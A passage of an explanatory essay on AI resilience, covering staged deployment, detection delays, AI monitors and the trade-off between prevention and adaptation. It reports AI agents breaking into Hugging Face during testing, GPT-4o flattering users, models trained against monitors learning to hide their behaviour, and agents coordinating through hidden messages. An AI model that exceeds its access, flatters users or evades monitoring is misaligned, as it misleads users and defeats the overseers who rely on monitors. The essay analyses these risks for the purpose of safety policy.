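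False alarms will sometimes trigger automatic responses. Suppose the chart raises a false alarm once in five years, a real rise occurs once in 20 years, and each restart costs £2 million. Over 20 years, the city would pay for about four unnecessary restarts and one necessary one, or £10 million in total. The rule is still worthwhile if acting three months sooner in the one real case prevents more than £10 million of harm.

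The best candidates for automatic action are steps that save time and that officials can reverse easily, such as the trading halts triggered by circuit breakers on stock exchanges. A rule that automatically withdrew a broad-spectrum drug from patients would be much harder to defend. Officials can take the dangerous steps themselves and rehearse them beforehand.

### Staged deployment

Companies can also limit the harm that builds up before anyone notices it. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives a new system to a few users, watches what happens and then expands access. This reveals a delayed harm only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to detect that harm.

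Suppose a harm takes 18 months to detect, and a company deploys a new model every three months, starting in month 0. When people detect the first model's harm in month 18, the company has already deployed six models and is due to deploy a seventh. If all six share the flaw and the company withdraws them immediately, harm from their last actions can still surface until month 36.

The next table gives the number of generations that go into use before anyone can judge the first.

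| Detection delay | New model every 3 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 months | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 years | 20 | 5 | 3 |

A staged release lasting days would have been enough to catch a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed over a weekend. For slow harms, a record of safe use may never apply to the system people are using, because the company has replaced the model by the time the record is long enough. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the related point that a safety claim about a system does not automatically hold after the system changes.

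A small first stage also makes a harm harder to detect. In the earlier example, a single laboratory needed 66 weeks to detect a weak rise in resistance, while ten laboratories that pooled their counts needed 13. Starting the planner in one hospital therefore means 66 hospital-weeks of exposure before detection, compared with 130 if it starts in all ten. Staging cuts the total exposure here by about half, even though detection takes about five times as long. It also leaves nine hospitals for comparison, which makes the cause much easier to find.

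Companies will object that they can't wait 18 months while their competitors release six new models. One answer is to introduce a new model at different times for different uses. It could start planning the delivery routes immediately, because people would notice a bad route within a day. An older model with a longer record would continue to choose the antibiotics. The patients would miss some improvements, and the company would have to maintain both models.

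Another problem, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, is that deployment rules don't cover what companies do with their models internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Staging would have to begin inside the company, with limits on what a new model can access during testing.

### AI systems as monitors

AI might be better than people at finding weak signals in large amounts of data. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) calls for AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like, flag deviations and contain threats before any person has noticed them. In the city, such a system could read every laboratory result and pharmacy order each night and combine indicators that no one now compares, but it could not make up for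 missing data from cultures that the laboratories never grew.

The best evidence so far comes from computer security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents have found previously unknown software flaws, and Google's Big Sleep reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The same tools can help attackers find flaws, so their net effect on security is uncertain.

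*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects evidence against relying on monitors to detect harmful behaviour by AI. Developers who train a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what it is doing. Monitoring becomes less reliable when agents are aware of it, and agents can coordinate through messages with hidden content. Großmann also cites a proof that no program can always determine whether a sufficiently general system's next action will cause harm. He accepts that such worst-case results do not rule out success in narrower settings. A monitor can be useful against a particular harm, such as unauthorised access to a server, without recognising every possible harm.

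A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the system it watches, particularly if both come from the same developer or learned from the same data. Suppose testers plant 100 faulty orders in the planner's records and an AI monitor catches 90, for an overall miss rate of 10%. If only 20 of the 100 are mistakes of a kind that the planner really makes, and all ten misses are among them, the monitor's miss rate for those mistakes is 50%. Engineers would treat it as a common-cause failure if the same blind spot led the planner to make a mistake and the monitor to miss it.

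The city can reduce the problem by choosing a monitor from another developer, giving it data that the planner does not control, and adding simple rules such as the ceiling on broad-spectrum drugs. It should also test the monitor on the planner's actual mistakes. The monitor and planner still won't be fully independent, since most advanced models learn from similar text, but testing lets the city measure how often the monitor misses mistakes instead of assuming a rate, at least for mistakes that someone already knows about.

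### Whether resilience weakens prevention

If people trust society to cope, developers may take less care and governments may allow riskier systems. Bernardi and colleagues leave this effect out of their definition, which measures the benefit of adaptation for a fixed set of AI systems available to a fixed number of people. But they also list as an advantage that adaptation could let companies release more models openly, and the risk from those releases would offset some of the added safety.

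Narayanan and Kapoor reply that relying on prevention has the same fault. A government that believes it has kept dangerous models out of the wrong hands may neglect to protect its hospitals and power grids, leaving them exposed if even one model leaks. Großmann similarly argues that waiting for a complete technical solution delays protection that society needs now. But he also criticises the view that institutions will keep AI's effects under control, because they change in response to AI and can create new risks.

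Both effects are plausible, and no study has measured which is larger for AI. Governments can fund both approaches, as they do in climate policy. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, and most of the rest presumably goes to reducing emissions. How well that balance works for AI depends on the harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes resilience and incident response plans as necessary, particularly when prevention is difficult. If a harm is irreversible, however, a better response is a poor reason to accept less care from developers, because it may come too late to help.
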